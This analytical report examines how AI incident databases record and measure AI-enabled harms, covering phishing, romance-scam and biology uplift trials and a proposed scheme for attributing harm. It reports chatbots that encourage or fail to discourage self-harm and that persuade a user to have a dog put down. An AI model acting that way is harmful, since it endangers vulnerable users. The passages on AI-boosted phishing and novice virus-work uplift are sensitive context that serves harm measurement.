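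Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional, but this doesn't mean that most are malfunctions, because her unintentional group includes ShotSpotter and other systems that worked. She also assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, which is reasonable but raises the unintentional total.

Which cause looks dominant also depends partly on how finely a scheme divides the others. Hoffmann groups errors, malfunctions and biased output together as AI failures, while MIT divides them among several domains. In the older set of 988 incidents, malicious actors were the largest category, with 283. System failures had 261, discrimination and toxicity 219, and misinformation 109. Combining those last three would give 589 incidents, or 60 per cent of the total, far more than malicious actors. That would somewhat overstate AI failures, because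 not all toxic content comes from a failure.

The remaining difference is probably due to timing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's yearly figures, the shares of fraud and of intentional incidents both rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. In the older set, 42 per cent of incidents were intentional. The tracker now covers about 1,600 incidents, and about half are intentional. If the older labels haven't changed much, roughly 60 per cent of the newer incidents must be intentional. Hoffmann's sample came from a database of about 1,200 incidents, so it included fewer of the newer ones.

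Jiao and colleagues, whose data come mostly from the OECD's monitor, attribute a smaller share of incidents to malfunctions. The model's own behaviour was the primary failure in 196 of their 1,331 incidents, or 15 per cent. Incidents involving children may be unusual in this respect, since so many concern sexual images that somebody made on purpose.

The databases therefore no longer record mostly malfunctions. But counting their entries can't show whether a malfunction is more likely to be recorded than another kind of harm, because that also depends on how many of each occur. Suppose that 1,000 malfunctions and 100,000 AI-enabled frauds occur in a year, and a database records 100 of each. Its charts would show equal numbers, but it would have recorded one malfunction in ten and one fraud in a thousand, making a malfunction 100 times as likely to be recorded.

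### Which misuses get recorded

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing such an imbalance, but it covers only generative AI. The study includes all 499 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC that the researchers judged to involve generative AI. For each incident, two of the researchers recorded every failure that applied and up to two groups of people harmed.

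In the study, 301 incidents, or 60 per cent, involved failures in how people used the AI. These included 198 cases of malicious use, the most common failure. Only 56 incidents involved *hallucination*, in which an AI presents false information as fact. Most of those harmed had never used the system. They were people shown in fake nude images, companies that paid out after a call from a fake executive, and artists whose work developers had used for training.

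Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most harms were not malicious and that the vast majority fell on the system's own users. They attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a self-driving car puts its passengers in much more danger than an image generator puts its users. But the earlier researchers used a language model to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand, which could explain some of the difference.

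The most revealing result for enabling harms is that the type of failure varied with what the AI produced. Text was the most common output, with 219 incidents, compared with 93 for images, 76 for video, 49 for audio and 62 for a mixture. Malicious use was the most common failure for every kind of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. So image, video and voice generators tend to enter the databases when they work but someone abuses them, while chatbots often enter because they generated false information.

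This probably reflects what victims notice more than how criminals use AI, since AI also writes a lot of spam. So the old claim about malfunctions still has a good deal of truth for text.

Li and colleagues allowed several failures per incident, which also let them describe events that a single label would distort. For example, lawyers have repeatedly filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot invented. The researchers coded these incidents as both hallucination and improper use, because the chatbot produced the false citation and the lawyer failed to check it, and the damage required both failures.

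The greater attention to malfunctions is clearer in what companies tell investors. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For each of 1,901 incidents involving these companies' AI, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk for 67 per cent of system failures and 58 per cent of frauds, but only 2 per cent of harms such as disinformation, surveillance and the concentration of power. One possible reason is that a carmaker whose software crashes may face a recall, while a company may never have to pay when its image generator helps to mislead voters.

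### How often two coders agree

All of these counts depend on different people or language models choosing the same label for the same news story. The MIT team tested this in a pilot with ten AIID incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the same reports, using the same instructions as the tracker's language model. They rated the severity of ten types of harm in each incident, which gave 100 pairs of ratings.

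The team compared the ratings with a measure called *quadratic weighted kappa*. It suits categories that have a natural order, because it penalises a large disagreement much more than a small one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the reviewers' ratings of the same item) / (average squared gap after pairing their ratings at random)

Suppose two reviewers rate four incidents on a scale from 1 to 4. One gives 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the other gives 1, 2, 2 and 3. They differ by one point on two of the four, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Pairing every rating from one reviewer with every rating from the other gives 16 pairs, with an average squared gap of 2. Kappa is then 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

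The MIT reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, meaning that their squared disagreements were 69 per cent as large as random pairing would have produced. This counts as "fair" on a common scale, though that label seems generous. The reviewers agreed more, at 0.56, when assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

Ten incidents are too few to show how well experts in general would agree. Kappa can also understate agreement when most ratings are identical, as they would be if most incidents involved only one or two of the ten types of harm. But low agreement on severity isn't surprising, because news stories often leave out how badly people were hurt. Li and colleagues filled such gaps by assuming the worst case. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Another coder might have waited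 for a vet's opinion before rating the harm.

The MIT team then compared eight language models' labels with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' own score on severity, but that score was only 0.31, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the humans. The reviewers' score measures how well they agreed with each other before discussion, while the models' scores measure how well they matched the reviewers' later compromise. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human standard after the team clarified the instructions, but this was on the same ten incidents the team had used to find the problems.

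Coders agree more about the type of harm than about its severity. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models sort incidents into MIT's 24 subdomains, and the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. On 100 incidents, the larger model scored 0.92 against a human coder across all the labels in the study. The comparison with the human is more reassuring, because two models from one company may share some mistakes.

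Agreement on causes falls somewhere in between. Jiao and colleagues checked coder agreement on 150 of their incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, and got 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the primary failure. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. Their coders had particular trouble telling improper use, such as by a careless debt collector, from malicious use, such as by a fraud ring. In the MIT pilot, all eight models comfortably matched the human standard on entity, intent and timing.

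The tracker's estimate that about half of incidents are intentional is therefore probably accurate enough to rely on. Adding up severity scores to judge whether misuse or malfunctions do more damage would be much riskier.

The MIT reviewers could use only the evidence in the reports, so their agreement measures how consistently people read the same articles. Adding coders wouldn't reveal a cause that the articles omit. If no reporter at the ring's trial mentioned that a chatbot had picked the victims, every coder would leave the chatbot out, and agreement would still be high.

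## Measuring enabling harm across a population

Even a carefully labeled record of the fraud ring can't show how many victims would have kept their money if the ring had never had a chatbot. Estimating that number requires outside figures, such as how many messages criminals send, how often people fall for them, and how much fraud there was before chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count of incidents can rise because people report a larger share of them, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more dangerous. Their method, SORT, is meant to separate these causes. It doesn't supply a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which has to come from experiments or crime figures.

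### The SORT method

SORT stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. An analyst first writes a question with those four parts. For the ring, the question might be, "Among the bank's customers (subject) who receive a scam message (opportunity), how many send money (risk event) per year (timeframe)?"

She then makes two estimates for each of two periods, usually consecutive years. *Harm* is the number of risk events. *Exposure* is how many people, uses or occasions there were in which the harm could have happened, which here means the customers who received a message. She grades each estimate by the evidence behind it:

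1. Direct measurement, from an authoritative source such as compulsory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a census and a survey about scams.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases mostly provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than the harm on record.

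Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure is rising | Harm per exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure is falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If an analyst can't tell which way one of the trends is going, the answer is *unclassifiable*. Mengesha and colleagues consider this finding useful because it shows where data are missing.

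Trends are easier to estimate than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database always records one case in 50, its count still doubles when the harm doubles. The count is no longer a reliable guide to the trend if the bias changes, for example because victims get better at recognising cloned voices.

The method works well for self-driving cars, whose makers have to report crashes. US regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The trajectory is therefore classed as "mitigating".

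### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study in Mengesha and colleagues concerns the number of conversations per year in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

A language model read each of AIID's 12 matching records from 2025 and gave a low and a high estimate of the harms described. The software added these up to get the range of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the total came from two composite records. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other concerned chatbot personas, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms.

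Neither record counts the risk event. A user with suicidal thoughts is part of the exposure, since the chatbot may respond well, and a persona could have had a thousand conversations or none. The range therefore mostly reflects a model adding up different kinds of things, and is not a margin of error around a true number.

The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. It had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

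For their main estimate, the researchers started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all US chatbot users, a group they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. They also used OpenAI's data to estimate that its default model responded badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, and 8 per cent by the end of that year.

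| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations where the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

This is "mitigating" again, with a weight of 59 per cent, against 32 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent for "escalating". The weights come from a simulation that varies each estimate within its likely error. (It treats harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so the weights are rough.)

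The 4 million figure is a much better guide to the scale of the problem than 12 records, but it depends heavily on one company's data. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so the fall in harm per exposure is the improvement OpenAI reported in its own models. They assumed that other companies' chatbots had improved by the same amount. OpenAI also measured its models on what it called "challenging" conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary ones may be lower.

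This estimate is a useful measure of how often chatbots failed people in distress, but it doesn't show how many people came to harm as a result. Most users who got a bad response probably didn't hurt themselves, and some of those who did would have done so whatever the chatbot wrote. Chatbots may also have talked other users out of hurting themselves. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents.

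### When AI multiplies the attempts

Under SORT's basic rules, an enabling harm can be labeled "mitigating", meaning its safeguards seem to be working, even as the number of victims grows. With the chatbot, the ring sends ten times as many messages and has ten times as many victims. If the analyst measures exposure in messages, exposure has risen tenfold while the harm rate has stayed at one victim per 500 messages. The rules count rising exposure with a flat harm rate as "mitigating".

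If she measures exposure by the number of customers the bank has, which hasn't changed, harm per customer has risen tenfold and the same ring is "escalating". (The version with weights would call both answers unclassifiable, because each has one flat trend.)

Mengesha and colleagues discuss this choice and prefer to count the people whom criminals actually target. That is the right choice for measuring whether people are getting better at resisting scams. But the chatbot helped the ring mainly by increasing the number of attempts, and dividing by attempts removes that effect. Analysts studying enabling harm should probably report both rates, along with the total.

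Data on failed attempts is rarely available, because criminals don't publish them. Cyberattacks against large financial firms and deepfake investment scams both came out as unclassifiable under SORT. In the cyberattack data, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70 per cent of the breaches had no record of the firm's size. For the deepfake scams, 21 matching records in the AI Incident Database represented between 23 and 970,166 harms.

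### Uplift trials in phishing and fraud

An experiment can provide the comparison that SORT lacks. In an *uplift trial*, researchers have some people work with AI and others with the next-best means, then compare the results. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in skill or ambition between the groups.

In the largest recent trial of personalised phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent fake phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Some emails were generic, and others used public information about the recipient.

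| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0 per cent is a share of the emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other three, it would be 10.4 per cent.)

In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the AI-personalised phishing emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. The two groups may differ in how readily they click. The researchers therefore overstate what the trial found when they conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, and so does their institute, BIFOLD, whose press statement, *AI Goes Phishing*, calls personalised emails three times as effective as generic ones.

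The same data allow a fairer comparison. The researchers randomly picked 600 of the staff with public information to get generic emails instead. Click rates in the six small groups these staff formed ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, with an average of about 6. Compared with that average, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7, which is still a substantial effect.

The size of the uplift also depends on what the criminal would have done without AI. If he would have written a generic email himself, a generic AI email gives him no advantage. If he would have spent seven minutes on each target, as the trial's human expert did, switching to AI would cut his click rate by more than half. (With only 99 emails, the expert's true click rate could plausibly be from 17 to 34 per cent.) But each AI email took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03. At these speeds and click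 rates, the expert would get about two clicks an hour and the AI about eight.

AI performed better in a smaller experiment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54 per cent of recipients clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent in a control group. With only 101 participants across four groups, the experiment could easily have missed even a 20-point difference between AI and the experts.

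The best evidence on longer frauds comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of *romance-baiting*, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks of texting before steering the victim into a fake investment. Each of 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18 per cent (about four).

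The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more. But the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the gap may be due to which app the volunteers wanted.

### Uplift trials in the laboratory

Biology is the other field with recent trials, because people fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the leading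 AI models and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. The judges didn't know which group had produced the results.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

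The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed. They calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help.

A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which wasn't planned in advance, suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video.

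Trials using computer-based tasks find much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that on eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The underlying study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had 57 participants, and most of the task sets were short or multiple-choice questions, which an AI that does well on exams would naturally help people answer. The laboratory trial is closer to what a biosecurity official wants to know, but its models are well over a year old, and today's could give a novice considerably more help.

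### Why uplift in a trial is not harm in the world

For a crime like the ring's, the number of victims is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. AI's overall effect is therefore a product of two changes:

relative risk = (attempts with AI / attempts without AI) × (success rate with AI / success rate without AI)

For the ring, this product is 10 × 1 = 10. The phishing trial fixed the number of emails in each group, so its click rates measure only the second factor, the success rate per message. If researchers ran a similar trial on the ring's messages, they would find no uplift, even though the chatbot had increased the ring's victims tenfold. The cost and speed figures therefore matter as much as the click rates.

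A large uplift can also lead to little extra harm. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one operation, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff did the texting, and a few senior people took over when it was time to extract a victim's money. If those senior people are already busy, an AI that wins more victims' trust may just leave more victims waiting for them. Insiders also reported that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, so the syndicates hadn't fully automated the texting.

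None of these trials measured harm itself, for ethical reasons. Czybik and colleagues counted clicks, and Gressel and colleagues counted app installations. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) only asked 180 US workers what they would do with AI-written phishing messages. The odds of a worker choosing to click rose by 28 per cent with each extra level of personal detail, but every worker knew the messages were fake. Even after a real click, a password manager, a suspicious colleague or the bank may stop the theft.

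The gap is even wider in biology. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials and had no police looking for them. They were also paid to attend, whereas very few people want to make a virus, and doubling the success rate does no damage if nobody tries.

The trials could also underestimate the danger, because the university had warned its staff that phishing emails were coming and the researchers used fairly modest AI models. A real attacker can use a better model and target people who have had no training.

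### Comparing crime before and after chatbots

Another way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to look at crime before people had it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared weekly reports before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the earlier weeks and another to the later ones:

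reports in week t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the release, 1 after) + d × (weeks since the release)

Here a is the starting level, b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump at the release, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. The forecast without ChatGPT extends the line given by a and b past the release.

Weekly reports of internet addresses involved in attacks jumped by 1.12 million (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), to about a quarter above the earlier trend. Weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722, to about three quarters above the trend. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and the correlation between successive weeks, the confidence interval for the jump in scam reports widened to between 58 and 1,342.

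Something probably changed around then, but the timing is odd for an effect of ChatGPT. Criminals need time to learn a new tool, so attacks would likely rise gradually, not jump in the first weeks. In the attack data, the trend after the jump was, if anything, slightly downward.

Criminals' own posts also suggest a delay. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found that AI was first mentioned in posts about carrying out a fraud 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in posts about getting the money out after 27 months.

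The jump has other possible explanations. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had collapsed less than three weeks before the release, which could have prompted new scams and more reports of old ones. Companies can connect their security systems to the site that collects reports of attacks, so a few large new users could raise its count even if crime didn't change. Luu and Samuel warn against treating their results as proof of causation.

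They mention that a control series would help, but didn't use one. A control series tracks a type of crime that chatbots shouldn't affect, such as copying bank cards at cash machines. Suppose email fraud rises from 1,000 cases a month to 1,600, while card copying rises by 20 per cent, from 500 to 600. If email fraud would also have risen by 20 per cent without AI, the baseline is 1,200 and AI added 400 cases a month rather than 600. The excess fraction falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

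However, if gangs switch from copying cards to email fraud because AI has made it more profitable, the control series falls and the comparison exaggerates AI's effect. The baseline also becomes less reliable each year. The level of fraud in 2022 is a reasonable guide to how much there would have been in 2023 without chatbots, but a poor one for 2026.

Complaint counts can also change because victims become more or less likely to report fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that share rose to 6 per cent, complaints would go up by a quarter with no extra fraud. Surveys that ask a random sample of people whether they have lost money avoid this problem, but many victims still couldn't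 say whether AI was involved. Some industry figures count complaints and others count confirmed breaches, and Francia and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can reliably tell whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

### What criminals' own records could add

Criminals know when they started using AI and what they did before. On the dark-web forum Dread, talk of AI is mostly about preparing fraud. Only eight of more than 1,000 AI-related events fell in the two stages where people carry out the fraud and extract the money. *All the Pieces Matter!* concludes that this only partly supports the common claim that AI opens cybercrime to newcomers.

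By contrast, when Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI in interviews from late 2024, all 34 people they spoke to reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. This is compatible with the forum finding, since people on a forum discuss what is new or difficult and may not mention a tool they use every day. A lack of forum discussion about AI is therefore poor evidence that nobody is using it.

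Both sources cover adoption, and neither measures how many extra people lost money. To estimate that, researchers would need the number of victims per worker before and after a gang adopted AI. Police sometimes seize this kind of record. AI companies could supply the dates when each gang opened its accounts, and banks could supply the payment records. If ten gangs adopted chatbots in different months, researchers could compare each gang's change in victims per worker with the change at gangs that hadn't yet adopted them. More ambitious gangs might have adopted chatbots first, but the records would show how fast they were growing before adoption.

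### Should incident databases measure this at all?

A defender of incident databases could object that they exist to help people learn from failures, not to measure how common those failures are. One well-documented plane crash can show engineers what to fix, however common such crashes are. On this view, a rise in fraud belongs in crime statistics, and AIID is right not to count it as an incident.

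Mengesha and colleagues, who include Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), write that incident reporting doesn't work for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too diffuse or private for anyone to report. They recommend using surveys and AI companies' data instead. Atherton likewise warns readers not to treat clusters in AIID as a measure of frequency.

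People still want to know how often harm occurs. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in banks, governments, universities and elsewhere. They wanted data on trends in harm so they could justify spending on safety, support advocacy, set insurance terms and update the EU's Code of Practice. Many were relying on news alerts and personal contacts. People who agree to discuss AI incidents with a researcher presumably want such data more than most, but they are also the people who use the databases.

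People already use published counts as evidence of trends. *AI Incidents Are Rising*, a 2025 article by Jeanmaire and Boger for the Future Society, a policy non-profit, calls for the United States to prepare emergency playbooks. The OECD publishes charts of trends in media-reported incidents. The misread count of AI-related child abuse reports came from a different kind of reporting system, but its spread from a newspaper to the press release for a Senate bill shows that a caveat does little to prevent misreading once a number is in circulation. No one seems to have systematically studied how often policymakers make this mistake with incident databases.

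The objection therefore justifies excluding statistical harms from the incident count, but not omitting them altogether. Learning also depends on knowing the scale, since the useful lesson from the fraud ring is that the same people now send ten times as many messages. AIID could link its record of the ring to the bank's estimate of the extra fraud and still count the ring as one incident.

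## Criteria for attributing harm to AI indirectly

To make a useful record of the fraud ring, an editor would have to note that the ring used a chatbot, what for, and how much difference it made. No current database has fields for all of this. The scheme below would add them. The combination is new and untested, although most of its parts come from existing databases, drug safety and research on uplift.

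### Involvement, contribution and responsibility

Whether AI was involved in a harm, whether it contributed, and who is responsible are separate questions. If a fraud ring used a chatbot only to correct a typo, AI was involved in the fraud but contributed almost nothing. If the chatbot let the ring defraud ten times as many people, it contributed a great deal, but its provider may still have done nothing wrong.

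Editors should answer only the questions about involvement and contribution. Responsibility depends on what the provider knew, what better safeguards would have cost, and which country's law applies. An editor working from a few news stories rarely knows any of this.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) sorted 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC partly by the responsible entity, which could be a malicious person, an organisation, a government or the algorithm itself. This helps researchers study how organisations fail, but it would be less informative for enabling harms, because a coder could correctly name the ring as responsible without showing how much the chatbot had contributed.

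Other schemes already assess contribution separately. The OECD's framework for incident reports distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. *The Agent Incident Registry* has a field for the AI's causal role, with a flag for debatable cases. Drug assessors also grade how likely a medicine is to have caused a reaction without deciding whether its maker was at fault.

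### The six fields

| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Evidence that someone used AI in the act | Log, admission, forensic trace or inference |
| Step the AI served | Finding targets, gathering information, making content or code, contacting victims, carrying out the act, or collecting and hiding the proceeds |
| Difference the AI made, compared with the next-best means | None, small, material or decisive |
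| Intervening actor | Named, described or unknown; the kind of act was documented, predictable or novel |
| Harm | Event or aggregate, with the number of victims |
| Confidence in each answer above | Known, estimated or unknown |

A *log* records what someone asked the AI and what it produced, and comes from the provider or the user's device. An *admission* is a user's statement that they used the AI. A *forensic trace* is physical or digital evidence, such as AI software on a seized computer or a hidden watermark in a file. (Sidhu and colleagues report that Nvidia says its models add watermarks to their output.) An *inference* is a conclusion from other facts about the case, such as one scammer holding thousands of different conversations at once.

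These labels describe the kind of evidence, not its strength. The ring's log might contain a message the ring never sent, and a defendant might falsely blame a chatbot to look less guilty. The editor therefore needs evidence that connects the AI's output to the act. A rule from Allmendinger and colleagues would help. Their coders must copy a passage from the source to support each label, and a label without one is void.

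The step matters because AI can help with only one part of a crime. A bank might respond to mass messaging with better filters, and to cloned voices by calling customers back before it releases a large payment. An editor can choose several steps. A field like this would also have prevented much of the over-count of AI-related child abuse reports, since Amazon couldn't have named a step that AI served.

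### How much difference the AI made

The editor compares what happened with what the same person could have done by the next-best means. She considers cost, speed, scale, skill and the chance of success, then grades the overall difference.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The actor would have done the same thing just as easily | The chatbot corrects a typo |
| Small | The AI saved some effort, but this is unlikely to have changed the harm | The chatbot saves ten minutes on a message to one carefully chosen victim |
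| Material | The AI plausibly changed whether the harm happened, when, how often or how badly | The ring sends 60 per cent more messages, which are as convincing as before |
| Decisive | The harm probably wouldn't have happened without the AI | The ring goes from two victims a week to 20 |

AI's contribution to a harm is "decisive" if it passes the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the AI. The "material" criterion covers many of the harms that this test rejects, such as those caused by a criminal ring that robs 60 per cent more people with AI's help.

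Where someone has measured the effect on the number of harms, an increase of a quarter would be a reasonable minimum for "material". At that level, one harm in five is extra. The figure is arbitrary, but it should be well below a doubling, or the database would miss the same cases that the courts' doubling rule does. Smaller increases can still matter across a whole country, and an aggregate entry can record them.

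A large percentage saving in time or money isn't enough by itself to attribute harm to AI. Finding an address in ten seconds instead of twenty halves the search time, but an extra ten seconds wouldn't stop an attacker. An editor also shouldn't choose the measure that makes the AI look most useful. In the German phishing trial, the human expert did better per email but the AI did better per hour, which matters more to a criminal with a long list of targets.

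The choice of next-best means can determine the grade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar comparison in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They call it *marginal risk*, the extra risk from releasing a model compared with the risk from existing models and other technology. Applying it to openly released models, they and their collaborators found a low marginal risk for automated searches for security flaws and a substantial one for fake intimate images. (That was in 2024, and models have since become much better at finding security flaws.)

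In an incident database, the next-best means should be the best option that doesn't use generative AI, such as a search engine, a template or a hired translator. Suppose the baseline included other AI models, and criminals could choose among ten equally good chatbots. Editors would grade all ten "none" because the other nine were always available, even if the chatbots together had increased fraud tenfold. Including existing models in the baseline does make sense for deciding whether to release another one.

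The degree of responsibility can't replace this comparison, because it doesn't measure how much the AI helped.

### The intervening actor and the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues record whether a source names an actor, describes a specific one without naming it ("a US regional bank"), or gives only a category such as "scammers". The same three labels can also be applied to intervening actors, so an unnamed ring with a known location and method would be "described".

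Foreseeability is harder, because it easily turns into a judgement about what the provider *should* have done. Editors can avoid most of this by looking only at what was public on the day of the act:

- *Documented*: people had already used similar AI for this kind of act.
- *Predictable*: people had done it without AI, or experts had warned that AI could help with it.
- *Novel*: the editor can find no precedent or warning.

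The police officer's use of facial recognition to find his former partner would count as at least "predictable", since officers have misused other databases in the same way. The grade describes the kind of act, not whether anyone could have predicted this officer's attack. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) similarly classified failures between people and AI agents by the observable evidence in the reports, not by supposed intentions.

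The harm field separates events, which have identifiable victims or a bounded campaign, from aggregates, which are changes in how often something happens. The victim count should separate the AI's users from everyone else, as the reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues does. They note that the European Commission's form focuses narrowly on users when recording who was affected. None of the ring's victims used its chatbot, so a count of affected users would be zero.

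The same template has reporters mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown. An editor's confidence is separate from the size of AI's contribution, since an editor can be certain that AI made a small difference or only suspect that it was decisive. Charts should never count "unknown" as "none". Sidhu and colleagues also want initial, follow-up and final reports to share one number, which would let an editor change "unknown" to "material" if a trial reveals the ring's logs.

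### Decision rules

1. Admit an incident if there is evidence that someone used AI in the act and if harm occurred.
2. State that AI contributed only if the difference was material or decisive.
3. Where the evidence supports only an estimate for a population, make one aggregate entry, with the excess fraction and its range.
4. Leave responsibility to courts and regulators, and link to their decisions.

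The admission rule is looser than AIID's, because an editor can keep the evidence without first deciding whether the harm would have happened anyway. It's also slightly looser than the rule Allmendinger and colleagues used to screen the OECD's monitor, because theirs required AI to be "part of how the harm came about". A fraud in which the chatbot only fixed a typo would be admitted but graded "none", so it wouldn't add to the count of harms that AI contributed to.

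Suppose a database admits 500 incidents in a year. Editors grade AI's contribution as "none" or "small" in 200 of them, "material" in 100 and "decisive" in 50, and can't grade the other 150. AI's contribution was then material or decisive in at least 150 incidents and at most 300. A chart should show both figures. If it showed only the 150, the count could rise as better evidence came out about old cases, even if criminals' use of AI hadn't changed.

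An aggregate entry might cover the country with 1,600 frauds a month. Analysts could only estimate how many there would have been without AI, perhaps between 1,000 and 1,300. The excess fraction would then be between 300 / 1,600 and 600 / 1,600, or roughly 19 to 38 per cent. The entry would give this range, the place and period, the source of the baseline, and anything else that might explain the rise. If the baseline could plausibly be above 1,600, the range should include zero.

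The figure is net of any frauds that AI prevented, and editors shouldn't turn it into 300 or 600 separate incidents.

### When almost everyone uses AI

If nearly every criminal has a chatbot account, finding one on a suspect's phone is weak evidence that AI helped with the crime. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI materially helped with a fraud, and everyone who gets such help has an account. If 5 per cent of other fraudsters also have accounts, finding one raises the probability to about 90 per cent. If 85 per cent of them do, finding one raises it only to about 34 per cent.

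The scheme therefore requires evidence that someone used AI in the harmful act itself. A log of a chatbot writing the message that a victim received is equally strong evidence of AI involvement even when everyone has an account. Any inference must rest on facts about the case, so a general claim that "most scammers use AI now" isn't enough.

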